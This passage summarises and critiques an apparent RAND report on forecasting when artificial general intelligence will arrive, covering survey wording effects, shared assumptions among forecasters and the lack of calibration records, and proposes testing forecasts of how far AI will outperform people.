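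*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviews forecasting methods. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. The report defines artificial general intelligence mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for it, and Sarma and colleagues treat this agreement as informative. But the agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasters who read the same news and one another's work can easily shift their estimates together.

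Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of this 69-year gap is reasonable, because employers need time to adopt machines that are already good enough. But Sarma and colleagues note that wording can change the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

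Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks several things it needs to check its forecasts. Too few forecasts have reached their dates for anyone to know whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, as models approach the maximum score or train on the questions. Few independent researchers test the influential models. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend using forecasts to prepare for a range of possible futures, and they want historians of technology, among others, to challenge the assumptions that current forecasters share.

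All of this work concerns when AI will reach some level or how it will score on a test. Nobody seems to have graded a set of forecasts about how far AI will exceed people. Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion come close, but two predictions are too few for a track record.

Forecasters could build such a record by predicting margins that researchers will soon be able to measure. Before the next persuasion trial, they could predict how many points an AI will lead champion debaters by under the same time and length limits. They could also predict the difference between the Brier scores of AI and superforecasters two years from now. If some forecasters used analogies and others didn't, the results would show whether analogies help with this kind of question. Good results would not prove that anyone can forecast the gap between humans and a superintelligence, but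 repeated errors on these smaller gaps would be a strong reason to doubt a forecaster's estimate of it.
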